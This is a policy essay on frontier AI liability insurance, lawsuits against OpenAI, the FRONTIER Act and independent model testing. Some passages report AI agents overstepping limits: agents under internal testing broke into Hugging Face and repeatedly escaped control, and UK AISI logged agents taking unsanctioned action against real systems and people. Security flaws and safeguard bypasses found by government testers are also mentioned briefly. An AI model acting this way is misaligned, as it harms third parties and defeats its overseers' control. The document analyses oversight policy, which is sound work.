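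Weil's proposal of July 2026 addresses the second consideration by legally requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer's money backs the developer's. The government would set minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent and followed standard rules of conduct, but it would not have to judge which models were safe.

The insurer would make that judgement, using its own specialists or an independent testing firm. It would set the premium from what it could observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of capability and safety tests, and how widely the developer deployed the model. It would charge more where the risk remained unclear, a surcharge Weil describes as "a tax on opacity and misalignment". A developer could lower its premium fastest by making its systems easier to assess, for example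 by letting outsiders test them.

The insurer would monitor the developer throughout the policy and could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a safety problem. Each policy would cover all of the developer's operations, including internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during such testing, where insurance for a released product might not have applied. The insurer would make a fresh assessment for any new frontier training run, any capabilities beyond those it had evaluated, and any decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which let anyone run it). Ordinary updates would stay under the existing policy. Unlike the certificate in the first version of SB 813, the policy would give the developer no immunity from lawsuits.

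### What a lenient assessment costs

Weil prefers insurers to hired auditors because an insurer loses money if it is too lenient. Suppose an auditor charges $600,000 to assess the model in the earlier example and reports a 3% chance of a $10 billion disaster when the true chance is 4%. The auditor keeps its fee, and the satisfied developer may hire it again. Its reputation suffers only if the disaster happens and people blame the audit. An insurer that made the same mistake on a policy covering the full $10 billion would charge about $86 million too little. If it overestimated the risk instead, the developer could go to a competitor with a more accurate price.

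Weil models the proposal on car insurance, which nearly every US state requires. Car insurers pay for the harm drivers do to others, so they have a financial reason to protect third parties even when their customers do not. They therefore fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Pedestrians have no say in which car a driver buys, just as Hugging Face had no say in which models OpenAI was testing.

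Compulsory insurance would also make the test in the example worth more to the developer than the $2.5 million it was worth without insurance, because the developer would get the benefit immediately as a lower premium. The table assumes that the policy in force at release pays for any later harm from the model, and that the insurer discounts at 3% and passes on the whole saving.

| Cover the law requires | Premium saved by testing if victims always claim | Premium saved if victims claim one time in four |
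|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $8.6 million | $2.2 million |
| $2.4 billion | $20.7 million | $5.2 million |
| $5 billion | $43.1 million | $10.8 million |
| $10 billion | $86.3 million | $21.6 million |

The test and the delay cost $20.5 million. If victims always claimed, cover of $2.4 billion would be just enough to make the developer test. If they claimed one time in four, the required cover would rise to about $9.5 billion. Insurance can make up for a developer's impatience and, up to the policy's limit, for its inability to pay, but it cannot help victims who never find out whom to sue.

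The insurer must also be able to pay. An insurer with $2 billion in capital can't lose more than that, however large the policies it sells. Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

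### Pricing without a loss history

Insurers prefer to base prices on records of past losses, and frontier AI has hardly any. Weil answers that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and can set that price high when there is little evidence. Insurers covered satellites before they had a record of satellite losses, and sold cyber insurance while they were still collecting data. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led them to form pools to cover nuclear reactors before any had melted down.

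A flaw in a widely used AI model could bring claims from thousands of businesses in the same week, and an insurer could not count on premiums from unaffected customers to pay them. Satellites are a poor comparison because one failed launch does not damage other satellites. Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, but Congress supplemented the coverage private insurers would offer with government money and a limit on liability.

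Some critics doubt that anyone could write a policy lasting several years for a technology that changes within months. Weil replies that commercial liability policies usually last one year and that insurers adjust premiums as the business changes. Employers, for example, pay workers' compensation premiums based on estimated payroll and settle the difference at the end of the year. But payroll is already in an employer's accounts, whereas a developer may discover a new capability only by testing for it, so an insurer would have to specify how often the developer must test.

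On political feasibility, Weil points to the FRONTIER Act, which would already require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. An amendment could connect those verifiers to insurance. Drivers, contractors and nuclear operators already have to show that they can pay for the harm they might cause, and Weil thinks an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing can afford premiums. He made this argument two months before the White House accord, which does not require insurance.

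### Losses too large to insure

No private insurer could cover a $16 trillion loss, so Weil limits compulsory insurance to harms that private capital can pay for. He suggests three other tools for larger harms.

Weil's first proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which allows a charge on every licensed nuclear reactor in the country after an accident at one of them. He would make every frontier developer liable for a share of a catastrophe that any of them caused. Suppose there are six developers, each with $10 billion in assets, and one causes $30 billion of harm beyond its insurance. Alone, it would pay $10 billion and go bankrupt. If all six shared the cost equally, each would pay $5 billion and the victims would recover everything. Sharing liability would also give each developer a reason to tell its rivals about flaws it had found, which would reduce the free-rider problem. But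 the developer at fault would pay half as much as it would alone, so it would have less reason to be careful unless the law charged it a larger share.

A public backstop could cover losses beyond that. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government shares the cost of extreme losses from terrorist attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year. Congress could choose a different limit for AI. A backstop would help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if they paid for it according to the risk they posed.

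Weil's third tool is punitive damages for near misses, set high enough to make the developer pay for the catastrophe it risked. Suppose a practice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $1.6 billion. If one in ten developers that followed the practice had a near miss and lost in court, each award would have to be $16 billion for the average cost to match the expected harm. An award that large would bankrupt many companies. US courts might also refuse to grant it, because the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution rarely allows punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation for actual harm. A near miss that cost its victim $10 million would usually lead to less than $100 million in punitive damages.

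Even without these tools, Weil expects insurance to reduce catastrophic risk, because many precautions work against both ordinary and extreme harms. The Hugging Face break-in involved weak safeguards and failed containment, which could also contribute to much worse events. This argument is persuasive for containment and security against theft, but weaker for biological weapons. A filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen may prevent very few ordinary claims, so an insurer with a coverage limit of a few billion dollars would give the developer only a small discount for it.

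### The suits against OpenAI

Liability law already applies to AI developers, and OpenAI faced many lawsuits in 2026. In February, a California court coordinated twelve cases in which users or their families allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The best-known private suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that his family relies on strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

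The states have put more emphasis on testing. Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google by a day. It says the model got one week of testing when it needed months, and that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Florida also alleges that OpenAI deceived customers by claiming that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety.

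Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October. They too allege that it misled people about its testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Some of the states also want courts to restrict development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

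California's suit, filed in November, is about harm that OpenAI's tests caused. The California Attorney General argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A developer that tested for longer could therefore address Florida's complaint but still face a claim like California's if it did not contain the tests.

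Most of these state claims rest on consumer protection law, so they depend partly on what OpenAI told its customers. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum penalty would be $10 billion. A penalty near that would give a developer a strong reason to make sure its statements about testing were true, though it could also do that by promising less.

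*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida, which has also asked for money, sought a temporary injunction on 28 September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state's lawyers wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." If the court granted the injunction, a judge would be imposing outside checks that Congress has not imposed.

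Early rulings in these and similar cases did not decide whether any developer had tested enough. In May 2025, a federal judge treated a chatbot from another company, Character.AI, as a product for the purposes of a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide (*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025). In April 2026, another federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). A third sent Florida's case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

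OpenAI's defences show how hard it can be to prove that a model caused harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in the Raine case, the company said ChatGPT had told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described risk factors from years before he used it. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The user and the chatbot were known in both cases, but someone suing over a cyberattack might have to identify the attacker and the model before a court could consider such arguments.

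### European law

The European Union has made causation easier to prove in some cases. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies strict liability to software, including AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, which could include its test records. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows this is likely.

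Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped businesses as well as individuals sue under national negligence rules. It would have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims of this kind still depend on each country's law.

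### What insurers cover now

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering harm from AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. It applies to commercial general liability policies, which most businesses hold against claims from other people, and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that insurers "are moving very quickly to limit this exposure". Her firm, Lathrop GPM, has also seen "absolute" exclusions, which remove all cover for claims involving the use or development of AI.

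According to LaPorte's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (2026), state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. That figure counts requests, so it does not show how many businesses have lost cover. The standard exclusion is optional, and the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies may still pay for some AI losses. A cyber policy, for instance, might cover a business whose logistics software fails.

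Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies that cover losses from chatbot errors. Weil cites both as evidence that insurers can price AI risk. But losses from chatbot errors are smaller and more frequent than the harms he wants developers to insure against.

An insurer that excludes AI altogether gives a developer no reason to test, because even a perfect result would not get it cover. An insurer that covers AI could ask for independent tests, and Weil expects insurers to use outside evaluators, but he does not name an insurer that requires such tests from a frontier developer. The nearest existing arrangement is AIUC-1, which is designed for AI agents used by businesses.

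If no insurer offered the required cover, a compulsory scheme could stop development altogether. Weil says that if a developer can't afford its premium and has to slow down, the system is working. That is reasonable when the premium reflects danger, but less convincing if insurers refuse to quote a price because they know too little. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' pending requests for exclusions quickly, and to require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that sell to public agencies. Such contracts could show whether a market for this cover exists before a law makes it compulsory.

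### Late claims and small developers

One-year policies are badly suited to harm that appears years later. Under a typical general liability policy, an insurer pays for injuries that happen during the policy period. If a model released in 2027 contributed to a disaster in 2032, the 2027 insurer would owe nothing and would have had no reason to charge for the risk. The 2032 insurer would have to pay, but it would be too late to test the model before release, and the developer might have closed or let its insurance lapse. The premium savings in the table therefore depend on a rule that makes the insurer at the time of release responsible. Insurers would then have to set money aside for each model for years, which would raise premiums.

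Compulsory insurance could also price out small developers. A $600,000 assessment would be a minor expense for a frontier developer but 6% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 million. Newcomers would also tend to pay the surcharge for unclear risks, even if their models were harmless, because they have no record to show an insurer.

Weil's proposal applies to frontier developers and would let the required cover vary with the circumstances, so it need not burden every start-up. But exempting companies just for being small would leave a gap, because a company that could never pay for a disaster has the weakest incentive to prevent one and could still publish the weights of a dangerous model. Basing the requirement on what a model can do would close that gap, but someone would have to test the model to find out whether its developer needed insurance.

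## The case for tests required by law

Insurers can only price a model's risk if someone tests the model. A law could require testing whether or not the developer fears lawsuits, wants a certificate or can find an insurer. It would also change what a careful developer loses by delaying a release to test the model.

In the earlier example, the test cost $0.5 million and the delay cost $20 million, while the test was worth $2.5 million to the developer. Suppose $18 million of the delay's cost is business lost to rivals. (In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounted for about the same proportion of a racing company's reluctance to wait.) If every rival also had to wait for a test, the developer would keep that business. The test and the delay would cost it $2.5 million, about what the test is worth to it.

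A law requiring every company to have its AI systems tested before release removes most of the competitive disadvantage of testing. The law still needs enforcement, because a company that skipped its test would take business from rivals that waited for theirs.

### Medicines and aviation

Supporters of compulsory testing often point to industries that already have it. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab, a researcher at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, argues that aviation, nuclear engineering and pharmaceuticals all require outside checks because commercial and organisational pressures make a company's own staff unreliable judges when the stakes are high. A drug maker also loses little ground by running trials before it sells a medicine, since its competitors have to run them too.

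Schwab gives two examples of what happens when outside checks are weak. The US Federal Aviation Administration gradually let Boeing's own employees certify its aircraft. Commercial pressure to avoid new pilot training contributed to poor scrutiny of a flawed control system in the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. Merck's painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market for years after the company's internal studies had indicated a heart risk. Estimates of the excess deaths are in the tens of thousands.

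Both products had passed a legally required approval, so these cases support a law that requires more than testing before release. The 737 MAX case suggests that a duty to test achieves little if the regulator delegates the checking to the company. The Vioxx case suggests that checks need to continue after release.

Medicines are also an imperfect precedent for independent testing. Drug companies usually run or pay for their own trials, and a public regulator with expert staff reviews the results. The regulator and the companies broadly agree on what a good trial looks like, and a pill does not change after approval. AI testers have no comparable agreement, and developers keep changing their models.

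### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House on 23 July 2026, after critics attacked their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte said the new bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

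The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. A developer has to meet both money thresholds, which cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
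| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with it. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to any staff, systems and records the auditor reasonably needs. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

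An IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. Its assessment covers models that only the developer's staff use, so it would have applied to OpenAI's internal testing before the Hugging Face break-in. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the IVO has seven more days to judge whether those fixes are enough. If the IVO later finds that a favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

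A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs and could order extra assessments at any time. The Under Secretary could also read the full reports and review redactions that seemed too broad. Under Anthropic's voluntary arrangement, METR could only list the important evidence that the company had removed.

Neither the audit nor the assessment has to come before a particular release. A developer must publish its own risk assessments by the time it releases a model, and say how much it used outsiders, but it doesn't need an IVO's approval. It could release a model months before the next six-monthly report. So the bill requires independent assessment of the company more than independent testing of each model. This avoids most of the delay that waiting for approval would cause, but it makes the bill's effect on testing before release depend on what the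 IVOs and the Under Secretary ask for.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

An IVO would judge a developer against what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets this standard if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading human control.

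As written, the benchmark compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so the developer of a very useful model could pass without taking every precaution worth its cost. In the earlier example, testing reduced the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 4% to 3%, which lowered the expected harm from $400 million to $300 million. If the model's benefits were worth $350 million, it would meet the benchmark only with the test. With benefits worth $1 billion, it would pass with or without the test, even though the test would avert $100 million of expected harm for $20.5 million.

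The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, and there is no agreed method for doing that. Much of the evidence would come from the developer, which has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

### Emergency orders and fines

If an IVO decides that a model falls short of the benchmark in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of imminent risk. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on such grounds.

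A company that broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum penalty for breaching the audit and assessment duties is $1 million a day. A developer that ignored one of these duties for three weeks could owe $21 million, slightly more than the test and the delay cost in the example. In Gan's model, however, a month's delay in a close race cost $165 million, more than five months of maximum fines. A court could also order the developer to comply.

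The IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. The bill gives developers no such immunity. Unlike an insurer, an IVO that was too lenient would mainly risk its licence and reputation.

### State law and the bill's progress

States could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their power to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Suits like Florida's against OpenAI, which rest largely on consumer protection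 law, could presumably continue.

This is narrower than the earlier draft's three-year ban on state regulation of model development. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that ban, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the new bill.

In September 2026 the bill was still with the two House committees that had received it on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. That September, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal requirement of outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

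### The rules already adopted

None of the three state laws requires an independent test of each model before release. The EU's code of practice comes closest, but companies choose whether to sign it.

| Rule | What it requires from outsiders | Start date | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nothing; large developers describe how they use outside assessors | 1 January 2026 | The developer decides how much outside assessment to have |
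| New York's RAISE Act | Nothing; large developers describe how they use outside assessors | 1 January 2027 | The developer decides how much outside assessment to have |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An annual audit of the developer's compliance | 1 January 2028 for audits | Applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation in addition to the developer's own | August 2025 | Voluntary, with exceptions for models at least as safe as one already assessed and for failed searches for an evaluator |

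Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the California and New York laws with parts of the EU's AI Act because all generally rely on developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they find. Schwab points out that a developer complies equally well with the RAISE Act whether it hires rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants."

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Its law otherwise closely follows those of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also cover outside evaluations in their published frameworks (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), but the required audit checks compliance.

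The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These penalties are high enough to discourage a company from skipping a $600,000 audit that doesn't delay a release, but they would do little to enforce a test that cost the company $20 million in delay.

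The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models but lets them do the evaluations themselves. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code of practice, which also calls for independent evaluators. A signatory can do without them if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance another way.

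### Twenty other jurisdictions

Compulsory evaluation is even rarer elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction surveyed legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the public evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found.

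The duties that do exist mostly fall on businesses that use or buy AI. These businesses can check how a chatbot handles their customers, but they cannot easily check whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

A strict rule in one place might still protect people elsewhere if developers applied it everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report two views on this. One is that a company can sell the same model worldwide and just give European customers fuller paperwork. The other is that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost more than following the code everywhere. The second view is more convincing for a safeguard trained into a model than for an outside test, because a developer could release the model in the United States before finishing its European tests.

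### Tests by government institutes

Public institutes already test frontier models, although developers have no general legal duty to cooperate. UK AISI works by agreement with the companies. CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and King notes that it has no authority to regulate.

Their tests have nevertheless led to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic also restructured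 its safeguards after the two institutes found a way around them.

These cases are good evidence that expert outsiders find flaws that developers have missed. But the companies involved chose to cooperate and publicise the results, so the cases are weak evidence of how an unwilling developer would behave. By contrast, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

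Government tests also carry the same risk as OpenAI's internal tests. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026, UK AISI disclosed 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A law that led to more testing would therefore need containment rules for the testers as well.

The Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year until 2029 and a role in overseeing the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act leaves both out. King wants Congress to fund CAISI anyway, so that it can supply tests and methods that others use for licensing and enforcement.

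### Finding enough assessors

The objection that there are too few qualified testers is strongest against continuing assessment. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If six companies each needed a team of that size all year, the law would require 36 specialists, more than two and a half times the staff AVERI was raising money for. That is a small number for a profession, but the specialists would also have to be independent of the companies that employ most of their peers.

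King expects the law to draw former AI engineers, insurance veterans and staff of government institutes into the business. IVOs could also subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, which would help with subjects such as biological weapons. This reply is plausible over several years, since few people will train to do assessments that no one is required to pay for. In the short run, however, new IVOs might simply recruit from the groups that now test models before release.

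The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for a shortage of IVOs. Very large developers would have a year to retain one, starting when the government first licensed an IVO with room for a client. The most demanding part of the law might therefore not take effect for years. But the year would start for every very large developer at once, even if the first IVO could serve only one of them. If no other IVO had a licence and room for a client within the year, the remaining developers could not comply. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry.

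### Frameworks written to be easy to satisfy

Schwab's main objection to the RAISE Act is that it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises 40 hours of expert red-teaming for each model and does 30, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does five. Only the first has clearly broken its framework, even though it did more testing. A compulsory audit of compliance, like the one in Illinois, would make this worse if developers expected auditors to catch every broken promise.

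She proposes that auditors check whether the developer follows its framework, repeat its tests of what a model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is adequate. She would also have assessors review very large training runs before they begin and send their findings to a regulator that could act on them.

The FRONTIER Act covers the first and last of the four. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, and IVOs would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks were adequate. King compares the two levels of scrutiny to marking an essay, where a professor can see at a glance that a student has answered the question but takes much longer to judge the argument. The bill does not specifically require IVOs to repeat the developer's tests or attack its safeguards, but an IVO would propose its methods when it applied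 for a licence, so the Under Secretary could turn down an applicant that planned only to read documents. Developers with less than $5 billion in revenue would face only the minimum requirements and the quick check.

### Outdated rules and new companies

The business groups' complaint that laws go out of date is weaker against a bill that leaves the tests to IVOs. Each IVO would have to explain how its methods would keep up with the technology, and would lose its licence if those methods became obsolete. King considers this flexibility the bill's greatest virtue.

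The thresholds are less flexible, because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one that takes 0.75 × 10²⁶, which would not count as a frontier model. King would let the Under Secretary move the limit in either direction, and would also cover models that do well enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

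The thresholds keep the burden on new companies low. A developer that had just become "large" would have spent $1 billion on AI over three years, and a $600,000 audit each year would add less than 0.2% to that spending. A start-up with a small budget would face no compulsory audit.

But the exemption also covers large companies with little or no revenue. King warns that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and so avoid the IVO requirement. With revenue of $50 million or less, it would also avoid the annual audit. He would apply the strictest tier to any developer that met either the revenue or the spending threshold.

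## Whether companies seek independent tests when nothing compels them

A legal duty to test would add little if developers already arranged the same tests voluntarily. Supporters of self-regulation think the leading companies do, and that the practice is spreading, while supporters of compulsory testing suspect that companies do just enough to avoid legislation.

### The promises of 2023

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The first was to red-team every major release of a new model, both internally and with independent experts.

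Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores (76%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Company scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% (Apple, which had signed only five months earlier) to 83% (OpenAI).

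All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which helps sell the models. Only eight (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI) had published evidence of outside red-teaming, and seven had published evidence of internal red-teaming. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitment, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

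The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17%. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%. The paper lists Palantir at 0% in one place and 100% in another, which accounts for the whole difference.)

A company could earn the point for outside red-teaming fairly easily. Anthropic earned it by working with biosecurity experts and taking part in a public red-teaming challenge. The indicator doesn't measure whether outsiders saw each new model before its release, although that is closer to what the companies had promised.

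In other ways the scores may be too harsh. Only one of the commitments called for public reporting, so some companies may have kept the others without publishing evidence. The researchers found no evidence of outside red-teaming at Amazon, but noted under another indicator that Amazon reported using it without giving the results. Counting Amazon would raise the total to nine. The version of the commitments that the first seven companies signed also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with weaker models could score zero without breaking its promise.

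The study can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were a better fit for the first group's existing practices. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the company signed.

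Companies also judged their own compliance more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment to share safety information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, listing what they did about each part.

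### What system cards count

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) identifies who carried out each of 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers did 68% of them internally, and the other 166 or so average a little over two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear on the cards of several developers, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Evaluators who work with several developers can compare their models, but if one evaluator has no staff free, several developers may lose a test at once.

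The mapping covers only companies that publish system cards, so it leaves out those that disclose least. The percentage can also mislead. If a card lists five internal tests and three outside ones, the outside share is 38%. If the developer adds five automated tests of its own, that share falls to 23%, even though outsiders did the same amount of work.

The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of their depth. UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's three weeks with GPT-5 could each count as one evaluation. Adan and colleagues use a standard called AEF-1, which requires that evaluators be free to put any question to the model and have enough computing power to repeat and adapt their tests. Evaluators must also have enough time, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results.

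*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes outside evaluations as increasingly common but reports little agreement on how to run them, what they should cover or what should happen to the results. Brundage and colleagues call the lowest of their four assurance levels "the peak of current practices in AI".

### Nine companies in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows the differences between companies most clearly. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, and a panel of seven experts graded them. The table shows who tested each company's flagship model before release, and the company's grade for risk assessment, which also covers internal tests.

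| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, CAISI and other red-teamers | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design | D+ |
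| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None specified in the system card | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None, by the company's own account | F |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | F |

Meta names the most organisations, but some of them helped to design biosecurity tests or interpret the results. Unlike OpenAI's, Meta's outside testers finished before most of the company's staff could use the model. Since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, a schedule like Meta's gives outsiders a better chance of finding a fault before it does harm inside or outside the company.

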